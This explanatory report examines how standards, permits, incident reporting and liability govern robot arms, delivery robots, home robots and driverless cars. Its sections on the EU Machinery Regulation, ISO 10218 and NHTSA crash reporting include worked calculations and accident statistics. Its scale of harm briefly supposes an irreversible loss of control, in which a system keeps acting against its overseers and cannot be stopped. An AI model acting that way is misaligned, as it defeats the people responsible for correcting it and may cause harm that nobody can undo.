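# Can oversight of autonomous robots and software agents prevent the worst harms?

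## What are autonomous bots, and what does an oversight regime do?

An autonomous bot is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The term covers physical robots, such as a welding arm in a car factory or a driverless taxi. It also covers software agents, which act through computer systems, such as an algorithm that trades shares or an AI model that can open files, run commands and send email from someone's computer. Governments and standards bodies try to keep each class of bots safe through an oversight regime, which is the set of standards, permits, monitoring, reporting duties and penalties that applies to that class. Most of these regimes developed in response to ordinary accidents, such as a crushed hand, a car crash or a day of trading losses. It is much less clear that they can prevent harms that kill many people at once or cannot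 be undone.

### Robots and software agents

The usual vocabulary for physical robots comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with "a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Under these definitions, the factory arm is an industrial robot, a reprogrammable manipulator with at least three axes. It has little autonomy because it mostly repeats a task program that a person wrote. The driverless taxi has far more because it has to choose a speed and a path through traffic that no programmer laid out in advance.

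How much autonomy a given robot has is harder to pin down. The ISO text mentions the quality of decision-making and independence from humans, but little more, and the draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps the same wording. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (2026) argues that this vagueness leads legislators to fall back on a robot's shape. One US bill, the Humanoid ROBOT Act of 2025, covers machines that resemble a human silhouette, so a court would have to decide whether a two-armed robot on wheels does. Another, the GUARD Act of 2026, goes by the number of limbs a robot uses to move, so it misses wheeled robots, which have the same security weaknesses as walking ones.

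Lassiter and Bent (2026) surveyed the field in *Defining AI Agents* and found no agreed definition of a software agent. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic requires a large language model that directs its own process and use of tools. A trading algorithm with fixed rules arguably meets OpenAI's definition but certainly not Anthropic's.

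Asking whether a person approves each action avoids that dispute. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a finer scale based on the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. The same model can wait for approval at every step or run while someone only watches. A crude script with authority to trade is therefore certainly an autonomous bot, even though a very capable system may not be.

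### The tools, in the order in which they act

Regulators have seven main tools. The early ones apply before deployment, which means use in the world by or for customers, not training or internal testing.

| Tool | What it can prevent | What it can only answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Known hazards, which engineers remove before the first sale | Hazards that nobody had in mind when experts wrote the standard |
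| Conformity assessment or self-certification | Sale of a product that fails the known tests | Faults outside the tests, or faults that a later update brings in |
| Permit | Use in places, hours or numbers that look too risky | A permit holder's bad conduct, by withdrawal of the permit |
| Monitoring in use | Accidents that near misses foreshadow | The first accident of a new kind |
| Incident report | Repeats of the same accident elsewhere | The accident in the report |
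| Recall or suspension | Further harm from the same defect | Harm already done |
| Fine or lawsuit | Carelessness, in companies that expect to pay | The injury or loss itself, with money |

European machinery law uses the first two tools. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, lists essential health and safety requirements, and technical standards spell out the details. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the machine meets those requirements. For most machines, the manufacturer does this itself through internal production control. This is self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its product meets the rules and no regulator approves it beforehand. An outside body has to take part only for the riskiest categories, of which the European Parliament counts six, including safety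 components whose behaviour changes through machine learning. Manufacturers of machines on a second, intermediate list may certify themselves if they follow standards covering all the relevant requirements.

The European Commission can move a type of machine onto the stricter list. It must weigh how likely and how severe the harm is, including whether it is reversible and how many people it could affect, and it draws on at least four years of accident data as well as serious near misses. New technology has no such record, but the regulation also lets the Commission list a machine type that poses a serious inherent risk if standards are missing or methods of risk assessment are uncertain. The Commission still has to act on that uncertainty, which is harder to justify than acting after a series of accidents.

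The EU's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. Of the four bots described at the start, it covers only the factory arm. The driverless taxi falls under vehicle law, and the trading algorithm and the AI agent have no moving parts. The regulation also excludes weapons and machines specially built for military or police use.

Even for machines, the AI-specific requirements are late. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that an EU law in force since 27 July 2026 moved those technical duties from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them, and the general safety requirements apply in the meantime. EUROGIP, which follows occupational risk in Europe, notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

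The United States puts less weight on rules and checks before sale and more on product liability, according to NYU's *Navigating Compliance Risks in Robotics Applications within EU and US Legal Frameworks* (2024). The paper describes California as closer to the European approach to autonomous vehicles and Arizona as more inclined to react after problems occur. The country has no comprehensive federal AI statute, according to the law firm Freshfields. Separate agencies oversee cars and medical devices, and states add their own laws.

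A permit governs use, unlike a product check. A regulator can allow twenty vehicles on certain streets at certain hours, look at the results, and then allow more or none. States can instead set general rules of conduct. According to Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*, Pennsylvania's Act 106 of 2020 classes delivery robots as pedestrians, requires motorists to yield to them at crosswalks, and requires the robots to yield to people on foot and on bicycles.

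Once a product is in use, the manufacturer does much of the monitoring. Where the risks warrant it, the European Union's machinery regulation requires manufacturers to test samples of what they have sold and, if necessary, to keep a register of complaints. Authorities can demand the source code when they need it to check compliance. That power will help less with machine learning, because much of a trained system's behaviour depends on numerical weights that nobody can read like a program.

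An incident report is a notice of an accident or malfunction that a company must, or may, send to an authority. Makers of machinery must tell national authorities immediately when they have reason to believe that a product breaks the rules and presents a risk. Under that wording, an injury from a machine that complies with every rule does not by itself trigger the duty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours that apply from 11 September 2026, according to *Physical AI*, an overview by the law firm CMS. Those deadlines concern security vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, so a robot accident that did not involve an attack would not trigger them.

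A recall is a formal correction of a safety defect. In European machinery law, the word means getting a product back from its user, but a recall of a driverless car is often a software update. A suspension is less targeted and usually faster, because it stops use before anyone knows the cause of the problem.

Fines and lawsuits come last, but the prospect of paying for injuries gives companies a reason to avoid causing them. Europe's revised Product Liability Directive, which updates the rules on such payments, will apply from December 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026). The incentive to avoid harm weakens as the possible damage grows, because once damages exceed a company's assets and insurance, a larger disaster costs it nothing extra.

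### The correction loop

Monitoring, reports and recalls form a loop. Someone detects a harm or a near miss, reports it, diagnoses the cause, fixes it, and checks that the fix works.

A fictional company runs 400 delivery robots in one city. An overnight update makes the robots underestimate how far they slide on wet paving. Each robot makes 20 street crossings a day, for a total of 8,000. It rains every day, and one wet crossing in 100,000 now ends in an injury, so the company can expect an injury about every twelve and a half days. On day twelve, a robot fails to stop at a kerb and breaks a pedestrian's ankle.

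- **Detect.** A bump sensor and a camera record the contact, and a remote supervisor sees the alert.
- **Report.** The company notifies the city that afternoon. The city suspends the fleet in wet weather.
- **Diagnose.** Engineers replay the robot's log, find the bad braking estimate, and realise that all 400 robots run the same software.
- **Fix.** They correct the estimate.
- **Check the fix.** They measure stopping distances on a wet test track, then let ten robots out in the rain for two weeks before they release the rest.

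In the last step, the evidence that matters is the stopping distances, but it is easy to rely on the lack of injuries instead. Ten robots make 2,800 crossings in two weeks. Even with the old fault still in place, the expected number of injuries would be 0.028, so two weeks without an injury prove almost nothing.

The speed of the response also matters. If the city had let the fleet run for the ten days the engineers needed, it would have caused an expected 0.8 further injuries. A fleet of 40,000 robots in equally rainy cities would have caused an expected 80. The larger fleet would have revealed the fault within hours, but each day of delay after that would have caused a hundred times as many injuries.

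The loop depends on four conditions, the first of which is that somebody notices the harm. If the sensor had missed the contact and the injured pedestrian had not complained, the robots would have kept operating. Damage by a software agent may be even harder to notice, because a wrong database entry gives no obvious sign.

Someone must also be accountable when a bot causes harm, with the duty and the means to remedy it. For a home robot, the candidates include the hardware maker, the developer of the AI model, the firm that combined the two, and the owner who gave a vague command (aifrontiersmedia, *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*). Courts have begun to address who is responsible. Li (2026) reports in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms* that a judicial official in Hangzhou has set out "layered liability" rules for harm by AI-powered robots.

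The third condition is that people can stop the system, ideally by putting it into a safe state, where it can cause no further harm. A factory arm is usually in a safe state when it is stationary and unpowered. But a delivery robot that stops in the middle of a crossing is not in a safe state, and a trading program may leave large unsettled positions behind when someone switches it off. This condition applies most directly to runaway behaviour, meaning action that goes beyond what the operator authorised and continues until something outside the system stops it.

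Finally, the first failure has to be survivable, because the loop depends on learning from it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a proposed governance framework for AI agents, contrasts an agent that commits changes to a code repository, which a programmer can roll back, with one that sends control commands to an industrial chemical process, where a mistake could cause a chemical release that nobody can undo.

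One real accident has gone through part of the oversight loop. On 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a crossing in Tallinn against a red light, and a city bus braked sharply and hit it. The transport company counted up to nine injured passengers, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*. The accident was easy to detect because the bus carried a camera and there were witnesses. A member of the transport company's board said the robot was at fault "in any case", but a robot cannot pay damages or rewrite its software. The police are investigating.

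The cause is less certain. In El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the chief operating officer of Starship Technologies, which developed the robot, suggests that darkness, a lit billboard behind the signals and the way the signals lined up may have confused it. He also says that its light sensor did not work properly. These explanations call for different repairs, because a broken sensor may affect only one robot, while a confusing street layout would affect every robot at every similar junction. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a case database, Starship kept its robots away from that junction during its investigation, which was a sensible first step but protected only that location.

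### A scale of harm

Harms from autonomous bots differ in how far they spread and in whether anyone can reverse them. Four levels are enough to sort them:

1. **A single injury or contained loss.** One robot breaks one ankle, or one agent deletes one customer's files.
2. **A common fault across a fleet.** Every copy of a system shares one defect, so many copies can fail in the same way at once. A harmless case occurred in Chicago in late August 2026, when an error at the start of the day made several delivery robots reroute simultaneously and clog a sidewalk, as their operator, Coco, explained in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).
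3. **A loss that spreads through a market.** One program's bad trades move prices, other programs and people react to the prices, and firms that never used the faulty program lose money.
4. **Irreversible loss of control.** A system keeps acting against the wishes of the people responsible for it, and nobody can stop it or restore what it has changed.

*Worst harms* covers level 4, level 3 once the losses spread through an economy, and any level 2 fault that causes mass casualties. An ordinary fleet fault does not qualify, even if it leads to many recalls.

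There is less evidence about harms higher on the scale. Injuries at level 1 are common enough for regulators to count and compare, but nobody has observed a level 4 event, and experts disagree widely about how likely one is. There is much less room for dispute about what the correction loop could do. A fast enough loop can still limit the damage at levels 2 and 3. At level 4 the third and fourth conditions fail by definition, so only the tools that act beforehand are left. This is why some proposals for advanced AI would require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to produce a safety case before deployment. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

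## Do safety standards protect people who work and live near robots?

Robot arms have worked in factories for decades, and their safety rules are more detailed than those for most other autonomous systems. The main document is ISO 10218, an international standard in two parts. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application: the arm, its gripper, the things it handles and the space around it. The current edition came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

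An ISO standard can have legal effect even though it is not a law. In the EU, a manufacturer that follows a standard on the European Commission's official list can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission added the new ISO 10218 to that list on 7 September 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*.

### How ISO 10218 makes a robot arm safer

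Most of the responsibility falls on the integrator, the company that sets up a robot for a particular job. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (Hamrikova, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) quotes the standard's explanation. A robot that moves boxes of paper tissues and one that moves hot metal bolts do similar work, but dropping the bolts is much more dangerous. Since no list of hazards could cover every installation, the integrator has to assess how each one could hurt someone, how badly and how easily, and then reduce the risk. Engineers normally try to remove hazards through design first, then put guards around any that remain, and rely on warnings and training last.

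The guard for a large welding arm is usually a fence. Its gate has an interlock, a switch that triggers a protective stop when someone opens the gate. Closing the gate must not restart the robot, because a second worker could still be inside. Someone has to reset the system deliberately. ISO (2025) lists separate provisions in Part 2 on unexpected restarts, people trapped inside the guarded space and overriding protective devices.

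An interlock can fail, so engineers give each safety function a performance level from a to e, based largely on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d allows less than one such failure per million hours. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required level d for almost all safety functions. The new edition sets a default level for each function, which a designer can change after a more thorough risk assessment. According to IBF Solutions, the default is still d for a protective stop but only c for an emergency stop. The lower level makes some sense, because the emergency button is a backup that works only if a person notices the danger and reaches the button in time.

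Even level d allows some failures in a large fleet. If 10,000 arms each run for 5,000 hours a year, they run for 50 million hours in total, and a given safety function could fail dangerously almost 50 times a year without breaching the standard. There should be far fewer injuries, because a failed interlock does no harm until someone opens the gate and relies on it.

A fence can't protect someone who has to work on the same part as a robot, so the standard provides three methods for this kind of work. In hand-guided control, a person guides the robot's arm by hand. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors slow or stop the robot as someone approaches. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but not hard enough to injure them.

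The force limits depend on the kind of contact, because an arm that bumps someone's shoulder pushes them away, whereas one that pins a hand against a table keeps pressing. Pressure matters as well as force. A push of 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag, produces 10 newtons per square centimetre if a padded surface spreads it over 10 square centimetres, but 1,000 through a tool tip of a tenth of a square centimetre. ISO puts the contact limits in an informative annex, which means they are guidance. The annex on separation distance is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard and uses separation distance to protect people must apply it.

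Hamrikova and colleagues describe experiments by researchers at DLR, the German Aerospace Center, to test how much force limits help. A lightweight KUKA arm struck lamb tissue and artificial skin, in some cases with sharp tools such as a knife or a screwdriver. Without collision detection, the tools cut and punctured deep into the tissue. The researchers saw no injuries when they limited the arm's force and speed, but they still concluded that a robot working next to people should not carry sharp-edged tools.

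A robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger during a chess tournament in Moscow even though it had force limiting. Tech Con, a company that supplied robots of that make, said the robot should have stopped on contact. Hamrikova and colleagues attribute the accident to poor integration: a rigid gripper, no sensor to detect a person and an inadequate risk assessment. A child was quite likely to reach in before the robot finished its move, though an adult who knew the machine might have waited.

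The 2025 edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". Only an application can be collaborative, and only after the integrator has verified and validated it. The change is sensible, but it makes safety depend on a very large number of separate assessments. Research that Hamrikova and colleagues cite describes the usual assessment methods as expert judgement, brainstorming and checklists. These methods are unlikely to find a defect inside the robot. In 2020 an advisory warned customers that three Universal Robots models could move unexpectedly after an error in an encoder, the sensor that measures a joint's position. An integrator could have done everything else correctly and still installed a robot with this common fault.

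### How far away a person has to be

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a calculation. The robot has to begin stopping while the person is still far enough away that the two cannot meet before it comes to rest. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring* gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that ISO has since merged into ISO 10218:

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*₁ + *Z*₂

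Here *S*ₕ is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops, *S*ᵣ is how far the robot travels before it begins to brake, and *S*ₛ is its braking distance. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1.0 metres per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react, then another 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The integrator adds a total of 0.1 metres for the last three terms.

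| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.4 s) | 0.8 m |
| The robot moves before it brakes | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.1 m |
| The robot moves while it brakes | stopping distance | 0.2 m |
| Reach and measurement error | margin | 0.1 m |
| **Minimum distance** | | **1.2 m** |

Two-thirds of the total distance comes from the person's own movement, so delays increase it substantially. Another tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres. If the robot moves at 0.25 metres per second, the most that ISO 10218 allows in its reduced-speed function, and brakes equally hard, the distance drops to about half a metre.

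The speed of 1.6 metres per second is a default for when a person's speed isn't measured. According to Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, the default rises to 2.0 metres per second at distances below half a metre. Neither speed covers someone who runs. A person running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres in the half-second that the robot in the example needs, so 1.2 metres would not be enough.

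Published examples give very different separation distances. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop, so the person's movement alone required 0.85 metres. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives only 0.236 metres for a Universal Robots arm with a top speed of 5 metres per second, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds and a stopping distance of 5 centimetres. That result leaves out the reach allowance and the uncertainty about where the person is. If the sensor needed 0.1 seconds to detect someone, the person and the robot would move another 0.66 metres closer in that time. The stopping distance also looks too short, because an arm that brakes evenly from 5 metres per second over the stated stopping time of 0.1 seconds travels 25 centimetres. The formula is sound, but its result is reliable only if the integrator enters accurate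 numbers.

Companies have a reason to limit how often a robot slows down, because slowdowns reduce output. Bricher and Müller used cameras and machine learning to find individual parts of a worker's body, so that the robot could go faster when only less sensitive parts were nearby. This shortened the work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They do not present it as a certified safety system, and they stress that the safety calculation must use the worst delay, so a neural network that is usually quick but occasionally slow would have to be treated as slow.

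### The tasks during which robots injure people

Robots rarely kill workers in the United States. Researchers at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health searched a federal census of fatal work injuries by keyword and found 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. A later count by Layne found only 41 between 1992 and 2017, probably because the two searches differed in what they accepted as a robot-related death. The lower count works out to between one and two deaths a year.

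Sanders and colleagues identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe injury reports that US employers file with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). According to a summary of the results by Hamrikova and colleagues, stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents and mobile robots for 23. The most common injury from stationary robots was finger amputation. Mobile robots mostly broke legs, feet and pelvises, often by running over a foot or driving into someone who had stepped into their path.

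The high number of amputations partly reflects the reporting rule. Employers have to report any amputation, but not a broken finger if the worker goes home from hospital the same day. The accidents still follow patterns. Robots moved unexpectedly during maintenance or adjustment, workers could easily bypass guards and interlocks, and some collision sensors could not detect a single limb. There were also repeated failures of lockout/tagout, in which a maintenance worker disconnects the power and locks it off so that nobody can switch it back on.

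*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers a larger set of cases, 369 accidents in South Korea from 2009 to 2019, all of which injured an operator. Between 27 and 49 happened each year. The robot trapped or crushed part of the worker's body in 191 cases and struck the worker in another 134. Injuries to the hands and fingers were the most common, with 113 cases, followed by injuries to the head or face, with 90.

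Most of the Korean accidents seem to have happened outside normal production. Maintenance accounted for 43% of them, and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened during operation, but mostly while a worker was dealing with something abnormal, such as removing an object from a robot without stopping it properly. Fences and interlocks work best when everybody stays outside, and these workers had a reason to be near the moving parts.

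Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the accidents directly to unsafe behaviour and want risk assessments to pay more attention to operators' psychology and personal traits. Their own case studies, three risk assessments at large electronics companies, suggest that the machines are at least as much of a problem. At two of the workstations, people worked less than 2 metres and less than 1.5 metres from a robot, respectively, with no physical barrier. Their protective equipment consisted of helmets, goggles and earplugs, none of which would save a hand from being crushed. One assessment found 27 hazards, 20 of which needed immediate action, and Lee and colleagues' example of such action is proper personal protective equipment. If companies start with this last and weakest form of protection, it is a bit unfair to blame the resulting accidents on the workers' personalities.

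These counts show how people get hurt, but measuring how dangerous robots are would also require knowing how many hours people spend near them. Korea's average of 34 accidents a year would be one for every 2,900 robots in a country with 100,000 robots, but one for every 8,800 in a country with 300,000. Lee and colleagues cite a finding that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries. But Korea also has one of the world's highest ratios of robots to factory workers, so its robots may be no more dangerous than those elsewhere. The counts also leave out accidents that fences prevented, so they can't show how much ISO 10218 has achieved.

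Comparisons between workplaces avoid part of this problem because they cover all injuries, not just those directly involving a robot. Burtch and colleagues found that severe injuries fell and minor ones rose in warehouses where companies had introduced robots. The robots may have taken over heavy and dangerous jobs, while the work left to people became faster and more repetitive. A count of robot accidents would miss strained wrists from that sort of work, which no fence or force limit would prevent, as well as the back injuries avoided because a machine did the lifting.

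### What European law will require from January 2027

ISO 10218 was developed around robot arms that stay in one place and repeat a program. The EU's Machinery Regulation adds requirements for machines that move around by themselves or change their behaviour through learning.

Under EU rules, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop it, start it or move it to a safe state from a distance (Mahler, 2024, *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*). The supervisor must be able to see the area directly or have some other way of knowing what is happening there. Depending on the risk assessment, the machine must also stay within a set zone or be able to detect obstacles. In a hospital, a robot that carries supplies could keep to the pharmacy wing, where the staff know how to behave around it, while one that uses the public corridors would have to detect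 patients and visitors.

The regulation does not specify when someone must be supervising the robots, or how many robots one person may supervise. Mahler expects technical standards, other laws and user instructions to settle these questions. Until they do, a company could meet the design requirement with a badly understaffed control room.

For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the manufacturer must ensure that the robot stays within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the robot, and it must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions. The manufacturer keeps this data for a year. Mahler points out that the first requirement may be difficult to apply because the customer often chooses the tasks. A hospital might buy a robot to carry linen and later fit it with an arm to open doors. The manufacturer's original risk assessment would not cover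 a door closing on someone's fingers, even if the robot had learned nothing new.

The data could be valuable after an accident, but their purpose under the regulation is to show an authority that the machine complies. An injured person might need another law to obtain them. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, proposes a separate monitor to record how each robot behaves. By the preprint's own analysis, the monitor would react too slowly to stop a robot, so it could help explain an accident but not prevent one. Nobody has yet validated the design in practice.

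The largest change since Mahler's article concerns machine learning in safety functions, such as a system that recognises people and stops the machine. Such a system needs an outside check, and as the law stood in 2024, this requirement also brought it under the EU AI Act, which has its own rules on human oversight and record-keeping. Manufacturers would have had to keep two kinds of records for different periods. The omnibus law of July 2026 addressed this overlap by moving the technical duties into the Machinery Regulation.

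Between January 2027 and August 2028, the Commission's deadline for writing those duties, an outside body may have to assess a learned safety function without the detailed AI requirements meant for it. The provisions on self-evolving behaviour will already apply, but they mostly describe a required result. They do not specify, for example, how often a camera system may fail to recognise a person crouching behind a pallet, which is the kind of figure an assessor needs.

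The Commission listed the new ISO 10218 under the old Machinery Directive, which the Machinery Regulation replaces less than five months later. Manufacturers will presumably need an equivalent listing under the new law to keep the same legal benefit.

### Walking robots and robots at home

There is no safety standard yet specifically for humanoids and other robots that have to balance. When ISO's members proposed one, ISO noted that companies were already using such robots at their facilities and that three existing standards did not cover them. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, ISO 10218 covers industrial arms but not the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for personal care robots, does not apply in factories.

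The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was still a committee draft in mid-2026. It deals with robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. Such a robot may fall over when someone cuts its power. For this reason, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, could use established methods to assess the light curtain and safety controller around a humanoid, but not the robot's own way of stopping.

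Even the finished document will leave gaps. It covers only the robot, with a separate part on applications to follow. The chess accident shows how much can go wrong in an application even when the robot has the right safety function. According to ISO's summary, the draft is also limited to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would cover a humanoid in a warehouse but not the same model in a shop or a kitchen.

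ISO 13482 is the relevant standard for robots in the home. The 2014 edition, which ISO (2014) still treats as current, covers robots that fetch things, physically assist a person or carry people. A revision covering service robots more generally was in its approval phase in mid-2026. ISO says the revision includes safety requirements for physical contact and more information on functional safety.

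Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticizes the revision in an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that it calls for manufacturers to identify hazards and assess risks but lacks the limits, test methods and enforcement needed to address how people and robots affect each other. For example, a person may change course because a robot is coming, and the robot then responds to that movement. He also points out that older people, the main intended users of many care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard.

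His point about enforcement is weaker than the others, because ISO has no enforcement power and governments would have to enforce the standard whatever it contained. The lack of test methods is more serious. Two manufacturers could assess the same risk, reach different conclusions about what is acceptable and both claim to have followed the standard. A buyer could not compare them.

Methods that work in factories also transfer badly to homes. The 1.2-metre distance in the earlier example would take up most of the floor in a small kitchen, and a robot that helps somebody out of a chair has to touch them, so a home robot must rely much more on limiting force. But a home may contain a toddler, a dog and a grandmother with fragile bones, while a factory can train its workers and keep children out. Lee argues against simply restricting where and how a robot operates, because a robot that needs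 standardised rooms and healthy adults would make a poor household robot.

Force limits also don't prevent bad judgement. Newer home robots run on models that combine vision and language so that they can act on vague requests in situations their programmers never anticipated. A robot could put a plastic jug on a hot stove, or bring a child a bottle of drain cleaner when asked, while keeping its distance, moving slowly and hurting nobody by contact. Lee says guidance related to ISO 13482 acknowledges incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard, but there is no binding test that a robot has to pass.

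Figure AI began testing its third-generation humanoid robot in homes in late 2025, and Unitree already sells a smaller one for $4,900, according to aifrontiersmedia. As of March 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had not finalised any mandatory standard for AI-enabled home robots. The commission's approach suits products that change little after they leave the factory, but a software update can quickly change what a home robot does. In Europe, Mahler notes that the Machinery Regulation excludes certain household appliances, so whether it applies to a home robot may depend on whether the robot counts as one.

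If a machine kills a worker in an American factory, the employer must tell OSHA within eight hours. But it is unclear which agency should receive, analyse and act on reports of injuries caused by robots in American homes.

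## How safe are driverless cars, and could a regulator tell?

In the United States, reports of driverless-car crashes should clearly go to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Those standards mostly assume a human driver, so they hardly cover how a computer should drive (Congressional Research Service, 2026). NHTSA therefore depends heavily on learning what has gone wrong on the road.

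The evidence so far is encouraging for one company, Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers in several US cities and have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. But researchers could establish this only because Waymo chooses to publish its mileage. NHTSA, the federal auto safety regulator, does not require any company to publish mileage, and without it nobody outside a company can calculate its crash rate.

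### What companies have to report

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required the companies it names, currently 106, to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. Waymo's is Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, which means nobody has to be ready to take over within those limits. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but a human driver has to watch the road the whole time.

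The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends anyone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle needs towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit something itself. The order applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if it handed control to a person just before impact. A company that reports late or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

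Earlier versions of the reporting order had no damage threshold for automated driving systems, so companies had to report even a car that scraped its underside entering a car park. The 2025 amendment ended the requirement to report many of these incidents, along with duplicate reports from different companies and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. It also dropped a one-day deadline for some crashes. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the estimated reporting work fell from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. Most of these changes seem sensible, but they make trends harder to interpret, because the number of reports could have dropped in June 2025 even if the cars drove exactly as before.

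The most important omission is mileage. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. As with the counts of factory-robot accidents, the totals therefore can't show whose machines are more dangerous. They can also mislead because a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that has to wait for customers to complain.

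In April 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, asked NHTSA to fix this. Its letter proposed monthly mileage reports by location for every fleet, a single record for each crash, and fewer redactions (IIHS, 2026). NHTSA declined the following month. It described the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects, not a way to produce "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and noted that it can request mileage during an investigation.

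A single crash report can reveal a defect without mileage data. But to tell whether crashes have become more frequent since a software update, a regulator needs to know how far the cars drove before and after it. If NHTSA requests mileage only after opening an investigation, it must already suspect a problem. Reporting mileage seems a small burden for companies, since a robotaxi operator can hardly run its business without knowing how far its cars travel.

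NHTSA has a better case for declining to collect reports of near misses. Companies would have to decide what counts as one, and a cautious car that brakes often might produce thousands. NHTSA also rejected independent verification, because checking each report would delay its filing. That is a good reason not to verify reports before they are filed, but NHTSA could still audit a sample afterwards. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) criticises the amendment for doing little about companies that underreport. NHTSA says it looks for missing crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

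### An independent estimate

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study that has not yet been peer reviewed. They wanted to compare Waymo's crashes with those that human drivers report to the police. This was difficult because companies had reported far more minor incidents than people do. Over half of all US crashes are never reported to the police, including about a third of those that injure someone.

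They started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates. General Motors, for example, owned the robotaxi company Cruise, and both had to report every Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. Two others had no usable description.

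For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of them had to agree on the answer. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver.

This filter reverses the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is almost twice the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers. With only the 64 crashes that passed the filter, Waymo's rate is 68% lower than the human rate. It would have been 88% lower if the researchers had kept only the 25 definite cases, so counting the doubtful ones was a cautious choice. The classification agrees reasonably well with other information in the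 records, which mention some police involvement in 68% of the definite cases but only 16% of the rejected ones.

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
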